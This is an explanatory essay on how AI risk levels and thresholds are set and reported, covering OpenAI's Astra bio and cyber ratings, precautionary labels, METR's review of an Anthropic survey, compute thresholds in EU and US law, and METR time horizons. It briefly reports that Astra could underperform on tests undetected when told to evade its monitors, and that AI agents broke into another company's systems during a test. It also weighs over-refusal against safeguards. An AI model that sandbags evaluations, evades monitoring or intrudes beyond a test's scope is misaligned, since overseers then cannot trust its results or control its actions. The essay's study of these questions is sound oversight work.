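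Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3, numbered sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which describe the size of each risk in words. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition covers events only up to 15 July, a gap that now seems long.

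### How OpenAI rated one model

OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The tests focus on practical laboratory skills, which are hard to learn from books. OpenAI compared each score with an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts did.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
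|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions and it may refuse some it could answer. This gives an upper limit on what the model knows. In the hands-on test, Astra passes the threshold of 48 correct answers out of 60 only with this adjustment, which raises its score from the equivalent of 38 to 54. To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed to know 10 of the 16 answers it refused to give. If it knew those as often as it knew the answers to the questions it didn't refuse, its score would be about 86%, so OpenAI was probably right to treat the threshold as passed.

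The thresholds are uncertain too. The one in the last row is the 80th percentile among 12 experts, so it depends heavily on how the third or fourth best expert happened to do. In the second row, the choice of 108 questions alone could move the adjusted score of 45% up or down by about 9 points, and a rise of that size would just reach the threshold.

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become **saturated**, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It decided to treat Astra "precautionarily" as High and added that laboratory studies with real people might change this conclusion.

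OpenAI publishes a fair amount about the uncertainty in the scores and some about the uncertainty in the thresholds. The only sign of uncertainty in the risk level itself is the word "precautionarily". OpenAI does not estimate the probability that Astra could really help a novice, and the safeguards are the same whether that probability is 10% or 90%.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four other tests, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. It came closest on a test of predicting how changes to a virus shell affect its assembly, where it scored 0.528 and the threshold was 0.6. OpenAI calls this threshold preliminary and says that setting thresholds for the other three tests was difficult. If OpenAI's experts had suggested 0.5 instead of 0.6, Astra would have exceeded one of the four thresholds.

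### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI took longer to decide the cyberattack rating and described its doubts more clearly. It rates a model Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

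The strict safeguards began with the first announcement. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, better protected the model's files, and began monitoring everything Astra did with software tools. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in that incident.

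The evidence improved over those weeks. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected it remembered some of them from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. In supervised trials, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. Experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

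Irregular, an outside testing company, had less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for the earlier model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Those failures are only weak evidence that Astra can't solve such challenges, since they are compatible with a success rate as high as 35%.

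Whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's decision seems reasonable, because a model that can do this twice can probably do it again. But another developer could apply the same definition to the same results and choose "High".

### Is a precautionary label a good idea?

Anthropic made the best-known early decision of this kind in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It said it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold for helping to make weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer for its user, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

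The rule for weighing errors in content moderation supports both decisions. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 99 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, a developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger reaches 1%. "We cannot rule it out" is a rough way to express a cut-off that low. Waiting for proof would also take time because laboratory studies are slow, and developers release new models every few months.

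Unnecessary safeguards make a model less useful because they block harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests, up from 94.3% for the previous model, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. The extra refusals are well worth it if the safeguards prevent a biological attack, but they achieve nothing if the model could not have helped an attacker anyway.

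The objection to precautionary labels is that readers can no longer tell from them whether a model has the dangerous capability. Suppose developers rate ten models "High", each with a 20% chance of having it. On average, two of them do. The developers may have been right to protect all ten, but a legislator who takes "High" to mean "can help a novice make a weapon" overestimates the number of such models by a factor of five. Someone who notices that no disaster followed could make the opposite mistake and dismiss all ten ratings as false alarms, including those of the two dangerous models.

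A precautionary label can also last a long time without any hysteresis in the rule, because the developer has to rule out the danger to remove the label and can't do that with a saturated test. Fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's High rating for Astra in biology was still precautionary.

Precaution is a good reason to add safeguards early, but not to describe a possible capability as an actual one. Anthropic's "ASL-3" label causes less confusion than OpenAI's "High capability" because it refers to the safeguards, while "High capability" sounds like a finding about the model. OpenAI's three announcements about Astra show how a developer can avoid this problem. OpenAI added the safeguards when its wording was "cannot rule out", and readers could still tell that "meets" was a stronger claim.

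### What "very low" means

Some risk reports give a verbal estimate instead of a fixed level. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument for this estimate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

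Anthropic argued that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The company's automated tests of this ability were mostly saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model could do the job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

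This answer can't support a claim of very low risk, because all 16 employees would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people state any percentage.

Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more sceptical on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. METR had no evidence that Anthropic had pressured them, but noted that following up only with people whose answers imply danger can bias the result. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed the next safety level.

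METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The "very low" rating therefore fit the risk better than it fit the evidence in Anthropic's report.

When the model came out, Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that ASL-3 was the right safety level but that the process for choosing it was breaking down.

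By November, METR was publishing an estimate with a range. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

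Numbers, like labels, can lose their uncertainty when others repeat them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two". The article leaves out the interval and credits AI with the whole increase in the rate of progress. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase, for example, progress without AI would be 1.4 times the old rate. AI would then be raising it from 1.4 to 2 times the old rate, a factor of about 1.4.

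A published interval also doesn't let readers check the estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal and list important evidence that it could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

### Cut-offs based on computing power

Lawmakers need a way to decide which models to regulate before anyone has tested the models. Several laws use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶.

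These numbers stay the same while developers learn to train better models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability starts at 10²⁶ operations and falls by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Operations needed | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | At the line | Yes |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Barely |
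| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The model is equally capable in every row. The category no longer covers the models it was written for, even though no one has made a measurement error.

Something like this may already be happening. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN pointed out that this figure includes the later stages of training, and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

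California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the state's compute threshold. But it requires a report with a new model only if that model is also above the threshold. The law can therefore cover Anthropic without requiring reports for most of the models it releases. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers more of them.

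The case for a computing cut-off is that it is easy to apply and hard to dispute. If a company uses 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity, it will reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The company knows this before training starts, and a regulator can check it against purchase records and electricity bills without a panel of experts having to agree on what "many hardened systems" means.

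The amount of computing that went into a model also doesn't depend on how the model behaves during a test, so the model cannot hide it. By contrast, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors, though this was an artificial setting.

A computing cut-off works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. If models below the line need no report, regulators may never learn that some of them were dangerous, and their records won't show that the line is in the wrong place. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, because they don't see whether those applicants would have repaid.

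Lawmakers have provided some ways to update these thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss accounts for more efficient training methods in that first stage. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same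 loss could therefore have very different abilities.

### Reporting a quantity with an interval

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon, has no levels. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow by about 21% in a month, so even a month-old risk report describes models noticeably weaker than current ones.

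METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. A simple version is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, the model would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks and 99% of 7-minute tasks. If b were 0.7, the 80% horizon would fall to about 1.7 hours and the 99% horizon to one minute. Small changes in the shape of the curve therefore matter most for high reliability.

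The intervals are wide. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were very long, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a human would need.

METR has disclosed other limits too. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) explained that its roughly 230 tasks often leave the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and that the curve is very sensitive to how models do on the easiest tasks. In January, METR (2026) said that it could not estimate 99% horizons with its existing tasks. Doing so would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, because even a model that passed all 300 could have a failure rate of up to 1%. The tasks themselves would also need to be almost free of errors. Being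 unable to estimate 99% horizons is a serious limit for safety, where rare failures often matter most.

Critics have used METR's data to argue that the uncertainty is larger still. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult. Hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. The critique was possible because METR publishes a method and a number that others can recalculate, which they could not do with a rating of "very low".

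Time horizons are also narrow, mostly covering software tasks that a program can mark. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks needing judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A long horizon doesn't establish that a model is dangerous or what a developer should do.

A risk level that triggers an action could be based on a quantity like this one. Suppose a developer promises stricter safeguards for any model whose horizon might exceed 40 hours, and defines "might" as having an interval whose upper end is above 40 hours. A model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours would get the safeguards. Readers would see that the developer was being cautious, that the best estimate was far below the threshold, and that better tests could settle whether the horizon exceeds 40 hours.

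### What the law asks about uncertainty

The EU comes closest to requiring this kind of explanation. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

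Astra's adjusted score on published lab procedures was 45%, below the 54% threshold. A company that added a margin of 10 points to allow for the small number of questions would get 55% and count the threshold as passed. OpenAI expressed its caution with an adverb, whereas a margin would express it as a number that a regulator could question.

Companies that follow the Code also explain when their justification would stop being valid, which commits them to some kind of revision. But the Code does not require probabilities, so a company could comply by expressing its estimate of a risk as a word such as "moderate" and leave a regulator to guess the probability.

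California requires large AI developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, along with summaries of their assessments. It lets the companies choose the thresholds and does not require them to state how confident they are in the results.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. How much the audits reveal will depend on what auditors can see and publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not do so or remove anything. A developer could also follow its own framework exactly and still ask its staff a question whose lowest answer is "<50%", and an auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its framework would approve that survey.
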